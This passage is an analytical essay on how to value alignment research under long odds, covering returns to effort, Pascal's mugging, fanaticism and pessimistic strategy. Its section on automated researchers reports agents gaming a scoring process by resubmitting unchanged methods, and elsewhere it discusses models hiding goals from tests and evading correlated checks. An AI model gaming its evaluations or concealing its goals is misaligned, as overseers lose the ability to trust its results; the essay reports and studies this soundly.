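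An alignment solution has no value if it arrives after irreversible harm, so success depends on how much work people have done by then. Suppose others will do another 10,000 researcher-years before the deadline. A newcomer's researcher-year then takes the total from 20,000 to 20,001, and the pessimist's estimate of the chance that it makes the difference falls to 1 in 1.75 million. If the deadline is closer and others will do only 1,000 more, the chance is about 1 in 960,000. A near deadline makes success less likely, but it makes an extra researcher-year slightly more valuable because others will do less work afterwards.

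This assumes that more people can always do the work faster. Some research takes a long time however many people work on it, because one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. If a solution needs eight years of such steps and the deadline is five years away, extra funding can't produce it in time.

Nobody knows when the deadline is. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that people should work on plans for a distant arrival of human-level AI as well as an early one. Logarithmic returns support this. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the deadline is near and a 20% chance that it is distant, and each case needs a different kind of research. If both kinds have the same logarithmic returns, the field does best by putting 80% of its effort into the near case and 20% into the distant one. If nearly everyone is preparing for the near case,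 a funder can do more good by funding research for the distant one.

### Several hard steps

Alignment may require solving several problems. Suppose there are three independent problems, each with the same range of difficulty as before. If the field has a 10% chance of solving each, its overall chance is 0.1%. Doubling the effort on all three raises each chance to 17.5% and the overall chance to 0.5%. If the field has a 50% chance of solving each, its overall chance is 12.5%, and the same doubling raises it to 19%. Doubling the effort therefore adds about 15 times as much to the overall chance when the chance of solving each problem is 50% as when it is 10%.

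If every step has to succeed, a low starting chance means we should expect less from extra work, even though the returns on each step are logarithmic. The log-odds model is closer to the truth here than the model of a single difficulty. Visible progress on one step therefore also makes work on the others more valuable.

Cotton-Barratt warns that nearly all the difficulty may lie in one sub-question. If researchers have a 95% chance of solving one part of alignment and a 2% chance of solving the other, the chance of solving both is 1.9%. Making the easy part certain raises this to 2%, while doubling the chance of solving the hard part raises it to 3.8%. A funder who counts papers or solved sub-problems could think the field is nearly finished when most of the difficulty remains.

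### Better uses of the same money

If a researcher-year costs $300,000 and has a 1 in 875,000 chance of success, the expected cost per success is about $260 billion, or $33 for every person alive. Most people would think this a bargain, leaving aside whether anyone should act on such a small chance. But a funder with $300,000 to spend needs to know whether spending it on something else would do more good.

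In the earlier example, developers build advanced AI with a probability of 50% and delay is worth 0.8. Research helps only if they build, so one researcher-year is worth 0.5/875,000, or about 0.6 millionths of a successful future. Suppose a campaign costs the same and has a one-in-a-million chance of persuading developers to wait when they would otherwise have built. If building would have had a 2% chance of success, the campaign is worth (0.8 − 0.02)/1,000,000, or 0.78 millionths, which is more than the research. Slightly different guesses would reverse the result, so a funder should be more confident that both options are worth considering than about which is better.

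Other funders may also react. Cotton-Barratt notes that a grant can attract money by showing that an area is worthwhile, or displace it by using up the best opportunities. If funding one researcher-year leads another funder to withdraw support for half of one, the field gains only half a researcher-year, though the withdrawn money may achieve something elsewhere.

The funder could also wait. Cotton-Barratt compares spending on research now with investing the money for a year and then spending it, and says the comparison should allow for changes in the cost of research. If that cost halved every year, money held for a year would buy twice as much research.

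### Cheap research by AI systems

The cost of some alignment research may already be falling this fast. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

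Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. It could read the other agents' results but not the test questions, and it wasn't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic says the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original and perfect scores, depending on the fault.

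Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though the $4 doesn't include the cost of the chips that trained the models.

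Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't test their ideas and revise them, and each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of the advantage was luck. The methods also had side effects. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a version of the study on Anthropic's blog, reports that all ten corrected models got worse at following instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 points. The check for lost abilities missed this because it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

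The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts from their results but warn that a future agent might try harder to hide its cheating.

In a more ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its work closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released version. Both figures come from an automated audit of the same ten faults, so they don't show that the two versions are about equally safe in general.

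If AI labour could completely replace human labour at these prices, the same money would buy about 37 times as much research. In the pessimist's example, raising the total from 10,000 to 370,000 researcher-years would give a 4% chance of success, compared with 0.8% for a doubling. But one more human researcher-year would then add only about 1/37 as much to the chance of success, because the field would already have so many.

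All ten faults in the study have benchmarks, so an agent learns quickly whether its method worked. The study therefore doesn't show that AI labour can replace human labour across the whole field. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much of alignment research has no clear test of success and that human judgement about it is systematically flawed. For instance, researchers can't safely give a dangerous AI the chance to do serious harm, so they have to infer how it would behave from tests on weaker models and in artificial settings.

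They also have to combine evidence whose errors are related. Five tests that each miss a deceptive model 30% of the time would all miss it only 0.24% of the time if their errors were independent, but 30% of the time if they all failed for the same reason. As with safeguards, independence is harder to achieve when the work relies on copies of one model, so Bowkis and colleagues expect research done by AI to make this problem worse. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers may also mean that most of its remaining mistakes are ones reviewers don't notice. Scientists usually discover such mistakes in later experiments, but a developer who released a misaligned superintelligence because of one might not get another chance. In that case, the extra research would have lowered the chance of success.

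Finding a method and judging whether it will work on a dangerous system are therefore separate steps, and both have to succeed. If cheap AI labour raised the chance of finding a method from 20% to 80%, each point added to the chance of judging it correctly would add four times as much to the overall chance of success. The same study that makes some human research look redundant could therefore make human research on judging methods more valuable.

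Alignment might also improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on it is harder to get. Chen and colleagues expect some serious faults to appear only when an AI works on a task for days, so each test for them will take much longer than 30 minutes. If AI labour also speeds up capability research, alignment researchers will have less time.

A funder who is thinking of waiting for research to get cheaper should distinguish between two kinds of work. Money spent on improving scores on existing benchmarks may buy far more next year. It is more urgent to fund the design of new benchmarks and research into how to check the work AI systems produce, because developers will need both before they can rely on cheap AI labour.

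## When one person's chance of making a difference is tiny

For the pessimist in the last section, an extra researcher-year had about a 1 in 875,000 chance of turning failure into success. That can still seem worthwhile because so much is at stake. But some people distrust any decision that rests on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, since the same reasoning could persuade them to give their money to a con artist.

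### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) presents it as a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times its contents. Pascal declines. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal answers that he trusts the larger promise even less.

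The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can give Pascal any finite number of happy days. Pascal values every extra happy day equally. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise, however generous. His wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it, so Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100. He finds no flaw in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

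Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) defends the moral version of this choice. He defines *fanaticism* as the view that a large enough prize makes a gamble better than a certain good, however small the chance of winning and however great the certain good. He imagines a donor who could spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund speculative physics with a 1 in 10^100 chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. A fanatic would fund the physics. Expected value theory, which multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the results, recommends the same choice unless there is a limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

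In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer. The stranger claims no magical powers, relying instead on the minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's whole future. If that future is big enough, the same argument could justify almost any request.

### Why a high p(doom) is no answer

Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, disagrees both with critics who call AI safety work a Pascal's mugging and with the common reply that it can't be one because p(doom) is high.

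He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a "1 in a bajillion" chance that he can do this, and the stranger points out that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. He adds that this can't be a Pascal's mugging, since the chance of hell is 50%. But paying would barely change that 50%, and the relevant probability is the chance that paying makes the difference.

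*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a forum post that defends work on existential risk, partly overlooks this. It says worries about Pascal's mugging are unlikely to apply to attempts to reduce a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. But Thornley's stranger offers to reduce a risk of 1 in 2, and his offer is still a Pascal's mugging.

Thornley nevertheless thinks that one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to take seriously. The outcome is still undecided, and he estimates that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can indirectly influence people who can change what happens.

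He gives no figure, and one can't be calculated from this argument alone. If influence has to pass through four people, and each has a 10% chance of passing it on, it gets through 1 time in 10,000. If each has a 1% chance, it gets through 1 time in 100 million. Both are far better than 1 in a bajillion, but they could justify very different careers. Everyone else, including people who want the opposite outcome, is also a few steps away from the same powerful people.

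### The chance of doing harm

In the coin example, the stranger either makes heads more likely or does nothing. A commenter on Thornley's post pointed out that AI safety work can also cause a catastrophe. Most people in the field seem to believe that some respected projects increase the risk, but they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone entering the field should consider the chance of causing a catastrophe as well as the chance of preventing one.

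Suppose a researcher's career has a 10 in a million chance of turning failure into success and an 8 in a million chance of doing the reverse, perhaps by encouraging developers to build something they would otherwise have left alone. The net benefit is 2 in a million, a fifth of what it would be without the risk of harm. If the chance of harm is 12 in a million instead, the career does net harm, and nobody can estimate such small chances accurately enough to tell 8 from 12.

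This makes it valuable to check which projects are harmful. Suppose a project will either raise or lower the chance of success by 10 in a million. If the researcher is 60% sure it will help, its expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 in a million. If investigating further made her 90% sure, the expected benefit would be 8 in a million. If it convinced her the project was harmful, she could drop it.

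### The case for ignoring very small chances

Pascal could have kept his wallet, whatever the mugger offered, by treating any sufficiently small chance as zero. Monton defends this policy in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

A common defence of expected value is that gains and losses average out over many decisions. According to Wilkinson, Monton replies that people live only once and make too few decisions for this to happen. Someone who took a one-in-a-million gamble every day for fifty years would have about a 1.8% chance of winning even once.

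In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring small chances as a solution to what became known as the St. Petersburg game. A player flips a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected winnings (½ × $2, ¼ × $4 and so on), so the total is infinite, although half of all players win only $2. A player who ignores every outcome less likely than 1 in 10,000 values the game at $13, because only the first 13 outcomes count. The chance of needing exactly 14 flips is 1 in 16,384.

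There is no agreed threshold below which a chance is small enough to ignore. A *Summary* of work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen lists several proposals. The Comte de Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, chose 1 in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old's chance of dying on a given day, a chance most people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton considers the threshold "subjective within reason".

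Ignoring small chances has odd effects whatever the threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that it makes people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. With a threshold of 1 in a million, someone wouldn't care whether a project had a 1 in 2 million or a 1 in 2 billion chance of killing everyone. The rule can also hide harm. If a career has a 12 in a million chance of helping and a 9 in a million chance of harming, a threshold of 10 in a million counts the benefit but ignores the harm, so the career looks four times as good as it is. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with Kosonen, describes how one version of the view makes people pay for things they could have kept for free.

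### The case against ignoring them

Wilkinson admits that fanaticism seems absurd, but he doesn't trust people's intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

He also uses Nicholas Beckstead's argument about a series of trades. Most people would give up the certainty of saving one life for a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion. They would then accept another cut of 0.0001% in the remaining chance for a vastly larger prize, and so on. Every trade looks good, but after about 13.8 million of them the chance of saving anyone has fallen below 1 in a million. To avoid this, a person has to refuse a trade at some point and say that no prize could make up for such a small loss of probability.

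*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay defending Monton's approach, accepts this. It proposes adding up the probability lost so far and refusing any trade that crosses the threshold. To make the threshold less abrupt, it suggests giving almost no weight to chances just above it. For example, people could count only the amount by which a chance exceeds 1 in a million, so a 1.01 in a million chance of saving a trillion lives would be worth 10,000 lives instead of about a million. This makes the jump at the threshold much smaller, but a large enough prize would make it as big as before.

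Wilkinson's most unusual argument involves the ancient Indus Valley, a civilisation historians know little about. Suppose a donor judges her options by the total value of everything that ever happens, and chooses a modest, certain benefit over a tiny chance of a huge one. She is very unsure how well life went in the Indus Valley, and therefore very unsure of the total. The modest benefit then barely affects her chance of reaching any particular total, while the gamble may affect it more. If extreme totals are likely enough, the gamble is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some, so it is hard to deny that the gamble is better.

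But if historians told her exactly how well life in the Indus Valley had gone, she would reject the gamble again, whatever they had found. So she has to make a choice now that she knows she would reverse with more information about the Indus Valley, even though neither option affects it. She could avoid this by considering only what her choice changes, but then she would have to reject an option that is at least as likely as the alternative to reach any given level of total value.

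Monton points out that people live only once. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, so enough of their gambles will succeed, though he concedes that this isn't decisive. Zhao argues similarly in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that almost everyone who thought about a whole series of decisions would want to maximise expected value in all of them.

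Neither reply works if the chance is small enough. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) imagines that Satan offers to flip a heavily biased coin every fifty years. Heads would create an immense number of happy planets, and tails would mean fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth. Even if humanity accepted all 20 million offers before the planet became uninhabitable, the chance of a single head would be one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). With a big enough prize, expected value theory recommends accepting every time. Kosonen concludes that cases like these force people to give up some principle of rationality that seems compelling. So we can't simply assume that either fanaticism or ignoring small chances is correct.

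### What happens when everyone ignores the same chance

Suppose 10,000 people could each work on alignment, each with a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. If they all follow a rule of ignoring chances that small, together they lower the chance of success by about one percentage point (10,000/1,000,000). If failure would kill all eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths, even though each person applied the rule correctly.

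In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that ignoring small chances doesn't undermine the case for protecting future generations. One of her reasons is that people plausibly ought to consider the chance that the whole group makes a difference. In her example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and people have many cheap defences. Each will probably fail, but launching a large number of them would almost certainly work. By an estimate she considers conservative, spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. A person who gave $10,000 of that would account for a reduction of only 1 in 10 billion.

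A commenter on the *Summary* objects that the donor controls only her own $10,000. Her choice doesn't affect whether other people give, so the group's chance of making a difference doesn't describe any option she has. Someone who cares only about the consequences of her own choices has no obvious reason to consider the group's chance.

Combining one person's decisions is easier to justify than combining many people's. Wearing a seatbelt for one mile prevents a death perhaps once in hundreds of millions of trips, but the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. A commenter on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts combining a driver's decisions, because if the tiny risk were a good reason to skip her seatbelt today, it would be just as good a reason tomorrow. He doesn't think this argument extends to strangers, whose decisions she barely influences.

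That seems right for a researcher deciding alone. But a government, or a funder who can pay for 10,000 researcher-years, chooses for the whole group, so it can't dismiss the work because each researcher-year has a negligible chance of making a difference. People who maximise expected value don't face this problem, because they don't discount a chance for being small.

### Voting and medical research

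EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk to voting. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, the chance of casting the deciding vote in an election with n voters is between 1/n and 10/n, depending on how close the election is. With 20 million voters, a chance of 4/n is 1 in 5 million. If the better party's victory would be worth $500 to each of 30 million people, one vote has an expected value of $3,000. Someone who ignored every chance below 1 in a million would have to ignore this one.

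A commenter on Thornley's post objected that voters help to maintain democracy even when they don't change the result. Another added that vote totals influence what parties do afterwards. A vote can therefore be worthwhile even if it had no chance of being decisive, whereas the case for an alignment career rests mainly on its small chance of changing the outcome.

We also have much better evidence about the odds in an election than in alignment research. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* proposes that even extremely small chances are worth acting on if they come from a well-understood model, as with elections and asteroids. He would heavily discount made-up probabilities because they could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The post's author would rather apply a definite discount, perhaps of several orders of magnitude, and then take the resulting estimate at face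 value. This approach is more useful for alignment because people can see how large a discount would change their decision.

When Thornley's commenters argued about cancer research, one said that a cancer researcher has a decent chance of contributing to a real breakthrough, since there are several every year. The commenter thought AI safety researchers find it harder to make a difference and to know whether they have. A new cancer drug also helps patients even if nobody ever cures cancer, but partial progress on alignment could be worth much less if a superintelligence arrives before researchers finish.

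Aviation safety may be a closer comparison. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and pilots train for engine failure although most will never need the training. No single training session is likely to prevent a crash. But *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that precautions such as seatbelts require almost no sacrifice, while fanaticism is a willingness to sacrifice any amount. Pilots' training shows that people can reasonably act on very small chances, but it doesn't show that someone should devote a career to one.

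### Where an alignment researcher stands

If someone ignores chances below some threshold, whether she should count alignment research depends on that threshold and on how much work she considers at once. At a 1 in 875,000 chance per year, a 40-year career has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of making the difference. In the last section's example, doubling a total of 10,000 researcher-years had a 0.8% chance of success.

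| Threshold | One year | A 40-year career | The field's next 10,000 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | Ignore | Count | Count |
| 1 in 1 million | Count | Count | Count |

Someone who maximises expected value has to compare research with other uses of the money. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* assumes that bednets save a life for about $4,000, so the $300,000 that pays for a researcher-year would save 75 people. If failure would kill everyone alive, a 1 in 875,000 chance of preventing it would save about 9,100 lives in expectation. If that estimate were a hundred times too high, the expected number would still be 91. For a funder who counts only people alive today, bednets become the better choice when the net chance of making a difference, after subtracting the chance of harm, falls below about 1 in 107 million.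 Above that level, the case for research doesn't depend on an absurdly large prize like the one Pascal's mugger had to promise.

On less optimistic estimates, the case for alignment research does depend on counting future generations. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of work by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill asks whether it is fanatical to spend $1 billion on alignment for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Counting only people alive today, that would save 80,000 lives in expectation, while the same money spent on bednets would save 250,000. Kosonen calculates that AI safety would beat bednets if humanity lasted another 265 years with a population of 11 billion. If each researcher-year had a 1 in 875,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, $1 billion would buy a 0.38% chance, about 380 times the chance in the *Summary*. So for most funders, how effective the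 research is matters more than whether to accept fanaticism.

The philosophical views clearly differ only when the odds are much longer. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes an independent researcher whose work has a 1 in 10^20 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the future could contain 10^24 people, the expected benefit is 10,000 lives. A fanatic would fund him, while the essay favors ignoring the chance and buying bednets.

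## Choosing work and keeping beliefs accurate under poor odds

A researcher can decide that a small chance of making a difference is worth acting on and still find it hard to keep going. She might drift into doing nothing or persuade herself that the odds are better than they are. People who are pessimistic about alignment have argued about how to avoid both mistakes, and philosophers have debated for longer whether the benefits of believing you will succeed can justify the belief.

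### Death with dignity

In the 2022 essay where Yudkowsky said he was trying a little less hard, he also asked people to help humanity "die with dignity" instead of setting their hearts on survival, because he thought humanity would almost certainly fail. He measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, so a project that doubles a tiny chance earns one bit of dignity, even if the chance still rounds to zero.

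One of Yudkowsky's examples was Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky expected this research to produce, at best, a speculative warning that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. He thought managers would find sensible-sounding reasons to ignore it. He still thought it better for humanity to fail after a warning than without one. And if he was wrong about something fundamental, people who had done this sort of work would be better placed to benefit from the surprise.

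The essay was published on 1 April, with a title presenting "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. A colleague of Yudkowsky's later said that the title was a joke but the pessimism was serious, and that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that people who see no decent chance of reaching a goal often do nothing, even when some action would still be better than the rest. Someone could avoid this by changing her psychology, but that is hard. She could also convince herself that some plan will probably work, or change her goal from surviving to improving the odds of survival. Yudkowsky prefers changing the goal because a false belief about one plan would distort her other beliefs and lead to bad decisions.

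Changing the goal can lead people to accept weaker plans. One critic imagines telling a man whose mother is starving behind a locked vault door to look for dignified plans and not to expect to open it. The critic would rather search for plans that open the door, while remembering that they will probably fail. People who only want to have tried, the critic argues, tend to settle for the first plausible plan.

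Counting dignity in bits can also mislead. Suppose the chance of survival is 2%. Project A would certainly double the odds, raising the chance to 3.9%. Project B has a 10% chance of raising it to 50% and otherwise does nothing, so the overall chance becomes 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2%, or 6.8%, which makes B the better project. But if someone scores each possible result in bits and averages the scores, A gets 1 bit and B gets only about 0.56. They can avoid this mistake by working out the overall chance of survival first and converting it to log-odds afterwards, if at all.

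### Playing to one's outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's strategy for the sake of argument but finds the slogan "dying with dignity" depressing. He points out that most people associate it with terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. His alternative, "play to your outs", comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which an "out" is a draw that could still save a losing player.

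Suppose a player has 40 cards left in her deck, and two of them would win her the game if she has saved enough resources to play one. If she spends her resources on defence, she will last a few more turns and then lose. If she saves them, she will win 5% of the time and otherwise lose immediately. A good player saves her resources, even though defending feels safer and she knows she will probably lose.

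Ladish adds that in real life people have to find outs before they can play to them. For alignment, this could mean searching for new research approaches, recruiting exceptionally talented people or looking for policies that would provide more time.

Readers objected to the comparison because a *Magic* player knows what is in her deck, while nobody has a list of all the ways AI development could go well. An apparent out may not be one, and the outs people have thought of may be a small share of the total. One out might be that the problem is easier than expected.

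A desperate plan can ruin outs that nobody has noticed. If the known outs add up to a 1% chance of survival and the unknown ones to 3%, the total is 4%. A drastic plan that doubles the first figure but halves the second lowers the total to 3.5%, yet its supporters would see only the doubling. Improvements that help in many situations, such as better tests, more trained researchers and honest communication between laboratories, are less likely to have this problem.

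Both writers warn against reckless or violent acts. Ladish says that most such plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that long odds don't justify carrying out a bad plan. Yudkowsky argues that people who propose breaking ethical rules for the greater good usually overlook most of the consequences. For example, someone who thinks of robbing a bank to help the poor may forget that the robbery would damage people's trust in banks and in the cause. He adds that it makes little sense to give up one's ethics for a plan that won't save the world anyway.

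One commenter worried that warnings might not be enough, because doing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment. A slogan that helps nearly everyone who reads it could still do harm overall if it convinced a few people that desperate measures were necessary.

### Impossible tasks and convenient assumptions

Someone trying to do something that may be impossible is working on the obstacle, but someone whose plan works only if the obstacle isn't there has stopped working on it. A participant in an online debate about alignment illustrated the difference with P = NP, the claim that every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists think the claim is false, though nobody has proved this. It is reasonable to try to settle the question, but not to design a product that works only if P = NP.

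One obstacle in alignment is that a model may learn to hide bad goals during testing. A researcher who tries to detect hidden goals is working on this obstacle, though she may fail. A developer might instead rely on ordinary tests because the situation would be hopeless if models could hide their goals, but he would then be assuming that the obstacle doesn't exist.

Work that depends on an unproven assumption isn't always a mistake. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and each theorem states that assumption so that readers know about it. Such work becomes a problem when people forget they have made an assumption, or add another each time they meet a new difficulty.

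Suppose a plan for aligning superintelligence works only if:

1. models don't learn to hide their goals;
2. a method tested on small models also works on large ones;
3. AI improves slowly enough for researchers to correct mistakes;
4. the leading developer adopts the method;
5. its rivals don't release an unaligned system first.

If a plan depends on five conditions, each with an independent 20% chance of holding, the probability that all five hold is 0.2^5, or about 0.03% (1 in 3,125). Even if the plan is certain to work when they do, a modest project that raised the overall chance of success from 2% to 2.1% would be worth about three times as much.

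The conditions may not be independent. If careful developers are likely both to adopt the method and to persuade their rivals to wait, the fourth and fifth conditions will tend to hold together, which raises the combined chance. In the extreme case where a single fact decided all five, the combined chance would be 20%.

Ladish also distinguishes convenient assumptions from steps that any successful plan would need. If every plan needs the last two conditions, they don't count against this plan when comparing it with others. Someone can reasonably work on getting developers to adopt safety methods while thinking that the rest of the plan will probably fail. The first three conditions still count against this plan if other plans could do without them.

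Yudkowsky rejects the common argument that it makes sense to rely on a convenient assumption because everyone will die anyway if it is false. He says this ignores other ways of surviving if the assumption is false, which the plan may damage or deprive of money and people. He also says that even if expected value could justify betting everything on one improbable assumption, a second such bet would be too risky, and people who reason this way rarely keep count of how many they have made.

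He may be too strict about a single, openly stated assumption. If a project adds one percentage point to the chance of success only when an assumption holds, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being true, the project adds 0.2 points overall, twice as much as the modest project above. His stronger claim is that in a field this difficult, a plan that seems certain to work in theory might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has none. He offers no data for these figures, but they are a useful reminder to ask how often similar plans have worked.

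### Spreading work over easy, middling and hard cases

A field can plan for several possibilities about how hard alignment is. In a 2023 statement of its core views on safety, Anthropic described three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, existing training methods are largely enough. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can reliably control systems more capable than people, so nobody should build them. Anthropic planned a mix of research that would help in different scenarios. It said that if the evidence pointed to a pessimistic one, its role would be to show that safety methods don't work and to raise the alarm.

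This differs from making a convenient assumption because every scenario keeps its probability, including the ones in which most of the research is useless.

A researcher who gives alignment a 2% chance of success might get that figure by combining three cases (the numbers are invented). She gives the easy case a probability of 1% and thinks alignment would have a 90% chance of success in it. She gives the middling case a probability of 9%, with a 12% chance of success, and the hard case 90%, with no chance of success. The total is 0.9% + 1.1%, or about 2%.

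Suppose three programmes cost the same:

- Work on the easy case would raise the chance of success there from 90% to 92%, which adds 0.02 percentage points overall.
- Work on the middling case would raise the chance there from 12% to 17%, which adds 0.45 points.
- Work on the hard case can't produce alignment, but it has a 1% chance of producing evidence that persuades developers never to build superintelligence. If that outcome is worth 0.9, as in an earlier example, the programme is worth as much as 0.81 points.

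She therefore can't choose an alignment programme for the case she considers most likely, because none exists. Her best options are alignment research for the middling case and collecting evidence that alignment won't work. Collecting evidence is better if it has more than about a 0.56% chance of persuading developers. She can't estimate that chance accurately, so the field should probably do both. One person may have to specialise, since splitting her week between them can mean making no progress on either. She can work on the middling case without telling anyone that it is the likely one.

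Anthropic's recent statements are consistent with this approach, but they depend on a judgement about which scenario we are in. Amodei believes people can build powerful AI safely, and Hubinger admits that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Both could be right in an intermediate scenario. But a company that makes its money by selling AI has a strong incentive not to conclude that it is in a pessimistic one. Anthropic warned in 2023 that signs of such a scenario might be sudden and hard to spot. Outside researchers should therefore be able to make that judgement too, and Anthropic should say in advance what evidence would persuade it to stop.

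### Confidence that helps to make itself true

The nineteenth-century philosopher William James thought it is sometimes acceptable to believe without evidence that you will succeed. He imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape from a ledge only by a dangerous leap of a kind he has never made. If the climber trusts himself, his confidence steadies his feet and he gets across. But if he has been reading William Clifford's "The Ethics of Belief", which says that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence, he hesitates until he is exhausted and then falls.

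Suppose the climber has an 80% chance of making the jump if he believes he will probably make it, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. If he is confident, his confidence is accurate. He has to jump either way, and he has no time to look for more evidence.

The climber example applies poorly to a researcher who thinks success is 2% likely. Her confidence might make her more productive, but it can't make alignment likely to succeed. If a whole career adds 1 in 22,000 to the chance of success, the figure used earlier, doubling her productivity would raise that chance from 2% to about 2.005%. If she convinced herself that the chance was 30%, she would still be wrong. Unlike the climber, she can also spend years collecting evidence and could do other work instead.

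James's argument does apply to smaller tasks. If a researcher finishes difficult experiments more often when she expects to finish them, her confidence that she will finish next month's experiment may be accurate.

Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, make the same distinction more generally. They allow that a belief can be justified if holding it makes it true, which differs from being justified because it would be useful. They doubt this helps much with difficult long-term goals, since believing in success is rarely enough to produce it.

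### What is up to the researcher

Berislav Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, defends a different kind of belief against the evidence. He argues that if doing something is up to us, our reasons for doing it partly determine whether it is rational to believe that we will. Someone who sincerely resolves to give up smoking can rationally believe that she will, even though most people who make this resolution fail. If she predicted her own behaviour from the failure rate, she would be treating her decision as though someone else were making it.

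According to Morton and Paul, Marušić counts an action as up to someone if she won't fail as long as she keeps trying. In the 3:AM interview *evidence agency and bad faith*, he says that promising something difficult is very different from promising something known to be impossible, because what is impossible isn't up to us.

In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler ask how people can consider evidence when making a decision without turning the decision into a prediction. In their example, a marathon's organisers assign starting places by lottery. A runner clearly doesn't control whether she gets a place, so she should predict that from the number of entrants, but she can decide whether to train.

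A researcher who puts the chance of success at 2% is in a similar position. Solving alignment in time depends on other researchers, on developers and perhaps on whether a solution exists, so she should base her belief about whether it will happen on the evidence alone. But she can resolve to work on it for three years and to publish her failures, and on Marušić's view she may believe that she will, even if half of those who start such work leave within a year. Morton and Paul would be more cautious about even this. They think people who start something difficult usually don't know whether continued effort will be enough, and so should watch for evidence that the goal isn't up to them.

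### How much bad news should change a belief

Morton and Paul want to explain how people can persevere without deceiving themselves. They argue that people often abandon a goal because they have lost confidence in reaching it rather than because they lack willpower. If everyone switched goals as soon as an alternative had a higher expected value, few would finish any project that goes badly for a long time.

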